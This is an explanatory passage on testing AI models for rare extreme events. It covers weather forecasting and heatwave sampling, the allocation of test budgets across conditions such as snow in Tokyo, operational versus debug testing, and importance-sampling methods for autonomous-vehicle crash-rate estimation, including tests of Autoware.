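Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports how Google DeepMind's model performed in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific in 2026, up to 6 September. The model's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the center's. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning.

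In October the model correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year. The eastern Pacific season was very active, with ten hurricanes, including three of Category 5. The strongest, Polo, had the second-lowest pressure on record there, behind Patricia in 2015 (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026).

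Good track forecasts are also consistent with the withheld-hurricane experiment. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds usually resemble ones in the training data even when the storm does not. This is why FourCastNet could predict the path of a Category 5 storm despite being trained without any strong storms.

As with the icy road, a good average can hide poor results on rare days. Suppose a numerical model's average error is 2°C on ordinary days and 3°C on record-breaking days, while an AI model's is 1.8°C and 5°C. If one day in 1,000 breaks a record, the overall averages are 2.001°C and 1.803°C. The AI model is about 10% better overall, but its error is two-thirds larger on the days when people most need a warning. The overall averages would be equal only if about one day in 11 broke a record.

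For this reason, Messori and colleagues recommend that researchers report results separately for extremes within the range of the training data and for those beyond it. They reviewed 73 studies and found that only a handful dealt explicitly with record-breaking events, and that those few generally favoured numerical models.

Lowry describes ECMWF's AI model as "absolutely atrocious" at forecasting hurricane intensity in 2025. In August 2026 the model's developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. But a correction fitted to past storms may also fail on a storm stronger than any of them.

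### Copying simulated heatwaves

Researchers who need more examples of extreme weather than the archive contains can simulate them. Ordinary simulation is inefficient because it produces a once-in-10,000-years heatwave only about once every 10,000 simulated years. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) made it more efficient in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* by using rare-event sampling, a form of importance sampling that copies simulations heading towards an extreme and drops some of the others.

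The experiment used 400 simulations of a summer in PlaSim, a relatively simple physics-based climate model. At set times, an AI model forecast how each simulation would develop, and the algorithm used those forecasts to decide which simulations to copy. It also weighted each simulation so that the copying did not distort the estimated probability.

An invented example with one round of copying shows how the weights work. Each of the 400 simulations starts with a weight of 1/400, and 100 of them look promising. The algorithm replaces each of these with three copies, which get a third of its weight, or 1/1,200. From the other 300 it keeps 100 at random and triples their weight to 3/400. There are still 400 simulations, and the weights still add up to 1. If 12 of the copies end in an extreme heatwave and none of the other simulations do, the estimated probability is

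12 × 1/1,200 = 1%

Without the weights, the estimate would be 12 in 400, or 3%.

No weather station has recorded a heatwave this rare, so Lancelin and colleagues checked their results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. Their 400 weighted simulations gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves in France and the US Midwest as rare as one in 50,000 years. With the same amount of computing, ordinary simulations were accurate only for heatwaves up to about as rare as one in 50 years. An older method, which chose simulations to copy by their current temperature, produced no heatwaves beyond a certain intensity, wrongly suggesting an upper limit.

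Used alone, the AI model estimated the frequency of heatwaves poorly, even for events expected about once a decade. It was still useful for choosing simulations, because PlaSim supplied the physics and the weights corrected for the choice. This is a sensible way to use a model that is unreliable for extremes, because a poor choice of simulations wastes computing time or misses some routes to a heatwave, but an AI error does not directly produce a false temperature.

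The check shows that the sampling method reproduces PlaSim's own statistics, but Lancelin and colleagues acknowledge that PlaSim may not match the real climate. A tester could partly check this by comparing PlaSim's more common heatwaves, such as those expected every ten years, with weather records. Even if they matched, PlaSim could still be wrong about much rarer heatwaves.

### Turning one hurricane into another

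Another approach starts from a real storm. In 2022 Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic to Canada. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have turned it west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. They used a weather model that combines physics with a learned component, and had a computer adjust the starting conditions 1,000 times to reduce

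*J* = (distance from the target)² + *a* × (size of the changes) + *b* × (jump in the first hour)

The first term is small when the forecast has very low pressure near where Sandy came ashore. The second penalizes large changes to the real weather, and the third penalizes changes that the atmosphere would quickly smooth out. The constants *a* and *b* set the strength of these penalties.

The altered Fiona turned west and reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of low pressure that merged with the hurricane. Hakim and Agrawal made similar storms from four other hurricanes.

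Nobody can compare such a storm with an observation, but they tested its plausibility in several ways:

- They made the penalty on changes stronger. At five times the original strength the storm reached only about 940 hPa, and at ten times, 950 hPa. Its intensity therefore depends partly on how much change the researcher chooses to allow.
- They ran the altered weather through a finer version of the model, which gave a similar storm of 929 hPa.
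- They compared the trough with weather-balloon records. It cooled to −22°C, while the lowest reading at one Virginia station for that date and hour since 1963 was −21°C, so the storm needs conditions at the edge of what people have observed.
- They made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the real weather, and none produced anything like the altered storm.

The last result means, by the zero-failure bound, that random changes of that kind would produce such a storm less than about 0.3% of the time. The method cannot provide the storm's probability in the real world. The model's grid is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. The model's unaltered forecast gave Fiona a pressure of 976 hPa when the real storm was at about 930 to 935 hPa.

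Researchers can test a generator of synthetic storms in the same way as FourCastNet. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model called StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas after removing 96 of the most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. For each removed storm, they gave the model the first hours and had it generate 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak rainfall.

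This is encouraging, but StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet because the researchers told it to generate an extreme storm. The result shows that it can produce realistic extremes on request, but not that it would have predicted them. Tsao and colleagues also stress that generated storms should be treated as scenarios, not as extra years of data. A city could use 100 of them to test its flood defences, but adding them to ten years of rainfall data would make severe floods look far too common.

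## Snow in Tokyo and the division of a test budget

As with generated storms, extra data on a rare condition can help with one task and hurt another. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), a voluntary guideline for companies from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), gives the example of snow in Tokyo, which falls on only one or two days a year.

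In one example, a self-driving car has to recognise traffic lights in camera images. Mistakes in snow could be dangerous, so the developers may need a larger proportion of snow images than they would get by sampling Tokyo's weather as it occurs. In the other, a model forecasts a shop's sales. If the developers train it heavily on the one or two snowy days a year, its forecasts for other weather may get worse and the shop may make less money.

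### Coverage and uniformity

AIST describes the conflict as one between two properties of a dataset, coverage and uniformity. Coverage means having enough data for every situation the system must handle, however rare. Uniformity means that situations appear in the dataset in the same proportions as in use. In a uniform set of 10,000 images from Tokyo, between 27 and 55 would show snow. Developers can hardly achieve both properties for very rare events. A uniform dataset would need 100 million records to include 100 examples of something that occurs once in a million records.

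To check coverage, developers first list the situations. AIST's short list for traffic lights has three colours, two times of day and six kinds of weather, which make 36 combinations. Its list for the shop has 1,400 combinations, and AIST expects real applications to reach about 10,000. Developers can't cover that many one by one, so they may check broad groups and use finer divisions only where danger or poor performance is likely. They can also drop situations that never happen, such as snow in a Tokyo summer, but they must keep rare ones that do happen, such as snow in spring.

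AIST generally favours coverage when safety matters most and uniformity when average performance matters most. The newest edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), exists only in Japanese. It keeps both snow examples and corrects the number of combinations for the shop, which the previous edition gave as 700. It adds that far too large an order could cost a business much more than its average profit would suggest, so even a sales forecaster may need some protection against rare errors. A later guideline on AI that combines text and images, AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), retains both coverage and uniformity.

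The requirements become stricter as the safety level rises. At level 0.1, the level of the refinery's fault detector, developers must check that dangerous cases have enough data. At levels 0.2 and 1, they must also estimate how often each dangerous case occurs and plan the amount of data in advance. For levels 3 and 4, the newest edition sets no criteria and advises developers to reconsider the design of the whole system. A traffic-light recogniser with no backup could well fall under level 3 or 4, because missing a red light can kill someone.

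Under these requirements, developers must plan the amount of snow data, but they choose the number themselves. The right amount depends partly on whether the data are for training or testing.

### Extra snow in training and in testing

Extra snowy days in the training data change the model. Suppose a shop sells 200 hot lunches on a cold, rainy day and 80 on a snowy one. One cold, wet day in 20 is snowy, and the forecaster cannot tell in advance whether it will rain or snow. A forecaster trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 194 lunches. If the developers repeat the snowy records until they make up half of the cold, wet days, the forecast falls to 140. The shop then runs 60 lunches short on 19 of every 20 cold, wet days.

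A traffic-light recogniser is less vulnerable to this problem because the snow is visible in the image, so a large enough network can learn to treat snowy scenes differently. But repeating images gives them more weight without adding variety, so the network learns nothing about wet snow at night from fifty copies of images from one snowy afternoon.

Extra snow in the test data leaves the model as it was, and testers can correct for it afterwards. Suppose they test 1,000 snow images and 1,000 others, and the recogniser fails on 50 of the snow images and one of the others. The raw failure rate is 51 in 2,000, or 2.55%. If snow makes up 0.5% of use, the failure rate in service is

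0.005 × 5% + 0.995 × 0.1% = 0.12%

The raw figure is about 20 times too high, and the weights correct it. A uniform test set of 2,000 images would have contained about ten snow images, too few to measure a failure rate of 5%.

The weights correct the proportion of snow images but not the choice of those images. A tester with too few images of snow in Tokyo might use some from Hokkaido, where many traffic lights are vertical so that less snow settles on them. The failure rate on those images might be wrong for Tokyo, and weighting snow as a whole would not reveal the error. Images from a single snowfall are also far from independent tests.

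### A formula for dividing the tests

Testers who can correct for any mixture are free to choose the one that gives them the most information. They begin by dividing the scenarios into strata, groups that they treat as units when they allocate tests. Here snow is one stratum and all other weather is the other. Each stratum *i* has four quantities:

- *W*ᵢ, its share of use, which comes from the operating profile
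- *c*ᵢ, the average harm from one failure
- *p*ᵢ, the failure rate
- *k*ᵢ, the cost of one test.

The total risk is the sum of *W*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ over all strata. This is the National Academies' sum with different letters. Testers don't know *p*ᵢ, so they run *n*ᵢ independent tests in each stratum and use the share that fail. The variance of that share, a measure of how much it would change from one set of tests to another, is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ. The variance of the estimated risk is therefore the sum over all strata of

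*W*ᵢ²*c*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ

One more test in stratum *i* reduces this sum by about *W*ᵢ²*c*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ² and costs *k*ᵢ. If a yen spent on snow reduced the variance more than a yen spent on other weather, the testers could improve the estimate by moving money to snow. They have the best division when the reduction per yen is the same in every stratum:

*W*ᵢ²*c*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*k*ᵢ*n*ᵢ²) = constant

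Solving for *n*ᵢ gives the rule that the number of tests should be proportional to

*W*ᵢ*c*ᵢ√(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*k*ᵢ)

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described the version with equal costs in 1934. Doubling a stratum's share of use or the harm per failure doubles its weight. The failure rate has less effect because it enters through a square root. If failures are rare, a rate four times as high only doubles the weight. Cost also enters through a square root, so a stratum whose tests cost 100 times as much gets a tenth of the tests it would otherwise have.

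### Dividing 10,000 tests

Suppose that snow makes up 0.5% of encounters with traffic lights, or just under two days' worth a year. The recogniser fails in 5% of encounters in snow and 0.1% of the others, and all tests cost the same. If all failures are equally harmful, the weights are

snow: 0.005 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.00109

other weather: 0.995 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.03145

Snow should therefore get 0.00109/(0.00109 + 0.03145), or about 3%, of the tests. If a failure in snow is 20 times as harmful, perhaps because cars take longer to stop, its weight rises to 0.0218 and its share of the tests rises to about 41%.

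Those shares differ from snow's share of the expected harm, which is about 20% if failures are equally harmful in all weather and 83% if a snow failure is 20 times as harmful. Failures in snow are common enough that testers can measure them well with a moderate number of tests, but in other weather testers need thousands of tests to see even a few failures.

The next table gives the standard error (the typical error due to chance) of the estimated risk for several ways of dividing 10,000 tests. Each figure is a percentage of the true risk.

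| Division of the tests | Snow tests | Error if harms are equal | Error if a snow failure is 20 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 50 | 28% | 52% |
| Best for equal harms | 335 | 26% | 21% |
| Best if snow failures are 20 times as harmful | 4,093 | 33% | 9% |
| Half and half | 5,000 | 36% | 9% |

When failures are equally harmful in snow and in other weather, the best division is barely better than a uniform sample. This supports AIST's advice for applications like the sales forecaster, where a mistake on a snowy day does about as much harm as any other. When snow failures are 20 times as harmful as others, a uniform sample would need about 340,000 tests to match the best division of 10,000.

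When snow failures are more harmful, giving snow 50% of the tests instead of 41% makes almost no difference, so testers need only a rough idea of the rates and harms to divide the tests well.

If each snow test costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, because it needs a closed track and a snow machine, snow's share of the tests falls from 41% to about 6%. Those tests would still take 87% of the budget.

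### Limits on failure rates, and the search for faults

Instead of estimating total risk, a safety authority might want evidence that the recogniser fails less than 0.1% of the time in every kind of weather. By the zero-failure bound, this takes 2,995 failure-free tests in snow and another 2,995 in other weather. As long as the limit is the same for both, the number doesn't depend on each condition's share of use or the harm a failure causes. A uniform sample would need about 599,000 tests to include that many in snow.

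The recogniser in the example would soon fail such a test, because its first failure in snow would come after about 20 tests on average. Its results in other weather would probably not be good enough either, because its true failure rate there is exactly at the limit.

A common limit requires many tests when there are many strata. Applying it would take about 108,000 tests for AIST's 36 traffic-light combinations and about 4.2 million for the shop's 1,400 combinations. A common limit also does not account for differences in harm. If the authority wanted a limit 20 times lower in snow because failures there are 20 times as harmful, snow alone would need about 60,000 tests.

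Developers who want to improve the recogniser instead want to see it fail as soon as possible, so that they can find out why. A test in snow is 50 times as likely to fail as one in other weather. A hundred tests in snow have a 99% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with about 10% for a hundred tests in other weather. Nearly all the developers' early tests should therefore be in snow.

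Several failures may have one cause. Five missed lights in snow could all result from snow on the camera's cover, and further snow tests would keep finding the same fault until someone fixed it. The rarer failures in other weather might have several causes that snow tests would not reveal.

### Testing by the operating profile or hunting for faults

Software engineers argued over these aims long before machine learning became common. Operational testing samples tests from the operating profile to estimate how often the program will fail in use. Debug testing is meant to find as many faults as possible, regardless of how often users would encounter them.

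*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compared random testing with partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and sample from each. Dividing the inputs helped little unless some groups were narrow and likely to contain faults, as snow is for the recogniser. Even when every test passed, partition testing as usually practised gave little reason for confidence in the program.

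Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared operational and debug testing by how reliable a program was after its developers fixed every failure they found. They constructed some cases in which operational testing was better and others in which debug testing was better.

The snow figures can show why. Suppose each stratum contains one fault, all failures are equally harmful, and developers fully repair a fault after seeing it once.

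| Where the fault is | Average tests to find it | Failures its repair removes per million encounters | Failures removed per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20 | 250 | 12.5 |
| Other weather | 1,000 | 995 | 1.0 |
| A condition that occurs once in 10 million encounters, where the system fails half the time | 2 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Snow is the better place to start testing because its fault is much easier to find, even though repairing the fault in other weather prevents four times as many failures. This holds unless snow makes up less than about 0.04% of use, or three and a half hours a year. The fault in the last row is the easiest to find but the least useful to repair. Looking for it before the fault in other weather would be justified only if a failure there were at least about 40 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

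Supporters of operational testing can point to real software with many faults like the one in the last row. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A developer who measures progress by counting repaired faults could therefore repair many without users noticing much improvement.

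Debug testing is most justified when a failure could kill someone, because a developer who relies on operational tests may first learn of a rare fault from an accident. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) adds that developers often have no precise profile, and that testers need to find rare faults in systems that must be highly reliable. A developer who finds that the recogniser misses red lights in wet snow can start repairing it without knowing how often wet snow falls.

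### The machine-learning version of the dispute

In machine learning, much of the dispute concerns adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. A researcher might change a few pixels in a picture of a red light until the recogniser classifies it as green. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, 2021) object that methods for finding such inputs usually ignore the operating profile and may waste the test budget on images that no camera would record. They propose searching for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in use, and give an initial design for doing so.

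Ranking tests by likelihood is a sensible way to avoid useless ones, but likelihood alone is a poor guide to safety. Even if a system were as likely to make a mistake in snow as on dry roads, the snow mistake would rank lower because snow is rare in Tokyo. Multiplying likelihood by harm would rank the snow mistake higher if it were dangerous enough.

A test with realistic inputs does not necessarily measure reliability. Dong and colleagues note that methods designed to keep test inputs close to the real distribution still aim to find as many adversarial examples as possible. A tester using one of these methods might report 500 failures on plausible images, but nobody could convert that number into a failure rate without knowing how the method chose the images.

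*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) combines the two approaches. Testers generate variants of each original test image, such as a traffic light seen slightly brighter or darker, and measure how often the classifier fails on them. They then weight each result by how common that kind of image is in use. A classifier that handles the original image but fails on many of its variants gets a lower reliability estimate, especially if the scene is common. The method is preliminary and still depends on a good estimate of how often each kind of image occurs in use.

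Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons and operational testing to the driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner assesses how the learner drives now. An hour spent on the hardest manoeuvre would give a poor estimate of the learner's accident rate. But Zhao points out that one set of tests can serve both purposes if testers choose the sample carefully and correct the results for how they chose it.

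Dividing the tests into strata is a simple way to do this. If testers draw 4,093 snow images at random from a representative collection, they should see about 200 failures, which gives developers plenty to study, and they can also estimate the failure rate in snow without bias. If they instead pick the images that look hardest, the estimate is no longer valid. The recogniser might fail on 20% of those images but only 5% of snow images in general, and testers could recover the general rate only if they knew how likely each image was to be chosen, as they do in importance sampling.

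Once developers have repaired the faults, they need new tests to assess the repaired version, and these must not include images they used to make the repairs. AIST similarly warns that when a customer supplies a test set under a contract, the developer must not train on it just to pass. For a safety-critical system, the best plan is probably to look for faults first, starting where the combination of share of use, harm and failure rate is highest, and to reserve a large part of the budget for later testing on an untouched random sample from each stratum.

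### When the rates, harms or shares are unknown

The formula for dividing tests requires the failure rates, which the tests are meant to measure. Testers can first estimate the rates with a small pilot of, say, 100 tests in each stratum. They should see about five failures in snow, but there is a 90% chance that they see none in other weather. Using a failure rate of zero in the formula would then assign no further tests to other weather, which makes up 99.5% of use.

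A simple remedy is to add one failure and one success to each pilot result. Five failures in 100 become six in 102, or 5.9%, and no failures become one in 102, or about 1%. If a snow failure is 20 times as harmful, the formula then gives snow 19% of the tests instead of the ideal 41%. Even so, with 10,000 tests the standard error rises only from 9% to 10% of the true risk. Testers could also make the pilot larger in other weather, where tests are cheap and failures are rare.

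Testers should also set a minimum number of tests for every stratum. Otherwise, a stratum that everyone assumes is safe might get almost no tests, and nobody would discover if the assumption was wrong. A minimum of 299 is reasonable where the budget allows, because a run without a failure would put the failure rate below 1%. AIST's 36 combinations would then need about 10,800 tests. A tester who cannot run that many could merge combinations that are likely to fail for the same reasons, such as green and yellow lights in fog, but should avoid merging those with very different failure rates. For example, if low sun behind the lights caused most of the failures in "other weather", it should have its own stratum.

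Harm is harder to estimate with a pilot test, because measuring it could mean causing accidents. Testers can instead try several values. If a failure in snow might be anywhere from 5 to 100 times as harmful as one in other weather, the best share of tests for snow ranges from 15% to 78%. An equal split is a good compromise, because its standard error is at most about a quarter larger than that of the best division at either end of the range. But the estimated risk still depends heavily on which harm value is right, and changing how the tests are divided can't determine that value.

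The share of use may also be uncertain. AIST's figure of one or two snowy days a year does not necessarily mean that 0.3% to 0.5% of encounters with traffic lights happen in snow. People may cancel trips when it snows or take taxis instead of cycling, and snow can stay on the signals after it stops falling. Where developers cannot justify a precise profile, Zhao suggests using a set of plausible ones, much as the National Academies propose for training.

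If the failure rate within each stratum stays the same, testers can account for a change in the profile by recalculating the weighted sum, without running new tests. If one failure in other weather counts as one unit of harm and one in snow as 20, the risk with one snowy day a year is 3.7 units per 1,000 encounters. If the service expanded into the mountains west of Tokyo and met snow on 11 days a year, the risk would be 31 units, more than eight times as high. With only two strata, the highest risk is at one end of the range of plausible shares, so testers have to check only the two ends.

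The effect can be just as large in other applications. Zhao describes an assessment of the language model GPT-4o that used a method called HIP-LLM. The model scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like those in the first test and the rest were like those in the second, the user could expect about 87% correct answers. A user with the opposite mix could expect about 59%.

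In the snow example, 10,000 well-divided tests leave a standard error of about 9%, while uncertainty about the weather can change the estimated risk eightfold. The developers would then learn more by recording how often their cars meet traffic lights in snow than by running another 10,000 tests. Those records would also take less work to collect, because nobody has to check whether the recogniser was right.

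## Simulated traffic in which dangerous encounters are made common

Dangerous traffic encounters are harder to collect than photographs of snow because each one develops over several seconds from the choices of several drivers. In a simulator, testers can make such encounters far more common than on the road. If they record how much more common, they can convert the results into an estimate of the real crash rate. This method is called importance sampling. The heatwave researchers applied it by copying promising simulations, while traffic researchers usually change how individual vehicles behave.

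### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names the problem that importance sampling is meant to solve. Dangerous events are so rare, among so many combinations of road, weather and behaviour, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. This is why Waymo needs so many miles to support a claim about deaths.

Rarity also makes training inefficient. A neural network learns through many small adjustments. For each adjustment, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network, and applies the average change, which is an estimate of the "gradient". If a dangerous event occurs in one example in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. When a batch does contain one, the software averages its effect with those of 999 ordinary examples.

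Liu and Feng prove a theorem about this dilution. Suppose that ordinary examples add only noise to the gradient, which cancels out on average. Ignoring them then leaves the estimate correct on average and makes it less variable. If the event has probability *P*, its rarity is

*r* = −log₁₀ *P*

so an event with a probability of one in 10,000 has a rarity of 4. If the size of an example's contribution also has nothing to do with whether the example is dangerous, the variance with the ordinary examples included is at least 10^*r* times the variance without them, or 10,000 times in this case.

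The assumptions don't suit every task, since a car learns to stay in its lane from ordinary driving. They do suit training simulated drivers to create danger, because those drivers learn nothing from an empty road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated driverless car crash by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to it. The network made no progress when trained on all the data, but it learned once the researchers discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was near.

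Liu and Feng add that in driving, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to one.

### Weighting the results back

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *A*(*x*) the probability that the car crashes in it. The crash rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*A*(*x*) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by another probability, *q*(*x*), doesn't change its value:

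crash rate = sum of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *A*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from *q* instead of *p*. A tester can therefore choose a *q* that makes dangerous scenarios common, run the car in scenarios drawn from it, count each crash as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a crash, and divide the total by the number of runs. The only condition is that *q* must be positive for every scenario that occurs in real traffic and can end in a crash.

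Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one run in 10,000, and one in ten cut-ins leads to a crash. If the tester makes cut-ins happen in half the runs, each crash gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000.

| | Ordinary traffic | Cut-ins in half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in a crash | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/5,000 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1/20 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 100,000 |
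| Runs needed to estimate it to within 30% | 4.3 million | About 800 |

If a share *s* of runs end in a crash and all crashes have the same weight, the number of runs needed at 95% confidence is

(1.96/0.3)² × (1 − *s*)/*s*

Either way, the estimate depends on seeing about 40 crashes, and the altered traffic simply produces them about 5,000 times faster.

If every run included a cut-in, about 380 runs would be enough. But the test would then miss crashes that happen without a cut-in. Leaving half the runs ordinary requires only about 400 extra runs.

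### One critical vehicle at a time

Real traffic has no single switch for cut-ins. Dozens of vehicles choose what to do many times a minute, and a tester has to decide which choices to alter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a system for doing this, which they propose for use by independent testers. It has four steps:

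1. Model natural traffic. The researchers fit the behaviour of simulated drivers to recordings of real ones and then add human error. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a red-light violation or an unsafe merge. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors until the simulated crashes resemble real crash records.
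2. Find the critical vehicle. For each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make, the software multiplies its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. It adds up these products for each vehicle and picks the vehicle with the highest total. If every total is zero, traffic continues naturally.
3. Change the behaviour of that vehicle, making its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All the other vehicles behave naturally.
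4. Record the weight, which is the natural probability of the chosen manoeuvre divided by its new probability.

The formula for the third step comes from an earlier version of the system, which Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, tested on simulated highways. If a manoeuvre *u* has natural probability *p*(*u*) and estimated crash chance *c*(*u*), its new probability is

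*q*(*u*) = *εp*(*u*) + (1 − *ε*) × *p*(*u*)*c*(*u*)/*C*

where *C* is the vehicle's total from the second step and *ε* is the share of natural behaviour that the tester keeps. Part I describes the same kind of weighted average, but the formula it prints omits the natural part and multiplies the dangerous part by 3,000. That can't be right, because the probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1.

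An invented example with *ε* = 0.5 shows the effect on a car in the next lane:

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Estimated crash chance | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 98.9% | 0 | 49.45% | 2 |
| Move over with a wide gap | 1% | 1% | 25.5% | 0.039 |
| Cut in closely | 0.1% | 10% | 25.05% | 0.004 |

The close cut-in becomes about 250 times as common. If the simulator alters traffic at several moments in a run, the run's weight is the product of the weights at those moments. A run in which the car first stays in its lane and later cuts in closely has a weight of 2 × 0.004 = 0.008, so if it ends in a crash, it counts as 0.008 of a crash.

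The weights are multiplied together, which is also why only one vehicle is altered at a time. Suppose each alteration gives a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is 1.25 after one alteration, 87 after 20 and about 70,000 after 50. With 50 alterations per run, 70,000 runs would provide about as much information as one unweighted run. Feng and colleagues' 2021 system altered only about six of the more than 350 manoeuvres that vehicles near the car made per mile, or between one and two in each 400-metre test. So few alterations were enough because most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States, crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal road injuries in 2018.

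### Speed-ups in earlier versions

The 2021 system needed about 500 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation for one model of a driverless car and about 6,000 times fewer for another. In the 2023 version, a neural network learned how strongly to alter the traffic. For a basic highway test, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer, to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and needed 156 tests on one and 117 on the other instead of more than 20 million on each.

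The simulated highway test included a good check of the weighting, in which the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The two methods gave similar rates for each type of crash. At the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, the ordinary tests would have included about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed an error of up to about a third. The check shows that the weighted results reproduce the simulator's own crash rate, but the simulator could still differ from a real highway.

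### Testing Autoware, a Lincoln and a Tesla

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the system to Autoware.Universe, free driving software that many researchers use. The simulation is set in daylight and fair weather at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has traffic lights, three roundabouts and a 30 mph speed limit. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps. It had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles.

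The laps revealed faults that a list of scenarios might have missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware replanned its path and then froze, a fault the developers fixed after the researchers reported it. Autoware also failed to yield to drivers who ignored its right of way. It sometimes stopped in the middle of a junction for cross traffic that had a red light, a limitation already described in its manual.

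Autoware crashed so often that importance sampling was hardly necessary. Ordinary simulation could have estimated its crash rate to within 30% in about 14,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would take about 14 million miles, so importance sampling would be most valuable for testing such a car. The result is a useful demonstration, but it doesn't show how well the 2026 system measures the crash rate of a safe driverless car.

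The researchers also gave Autoware a separate test of individual scenarios, which they compare to a human driving test. Routine situations are worth including because, in a study cited in Part I, more than 90% of crashes involving driverless cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

For each of 14 skills, the testers varied the details of a scenario, such as the distance and speed of a vehicle cutting in. They calculated how hard the car would have to brake and compared this with recordings of human drivers. They left out trivial cases and those that no recorded human could have handled, tested difficult cases more densely than easy ones, and ran each case three times. Autoware passed six skills and failed eight, with a single collision counting as failure. The table shows some of the skills.

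| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |

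These percentages are unweighted, so they are not crash rates in service. Some passes also reflect extreme caution. Autoware overreacted in about 80% of the cut-in runs, which could lead to a rear-end collision on a real road.

When the testers conclude from a few dozen cases that a car has a skill, they assume that if it passes one case, it will probably pass similar ones. That assumption is questionable. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-source driving systems for a related property, that passing a hard test implies passing easier ones, and found that most lacked it. A car might brake for a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but swerve around one that cuts in 20 metres ahead and hit something else. Testers could look for such failures by adding some randomly chosen cases, including easy ones.

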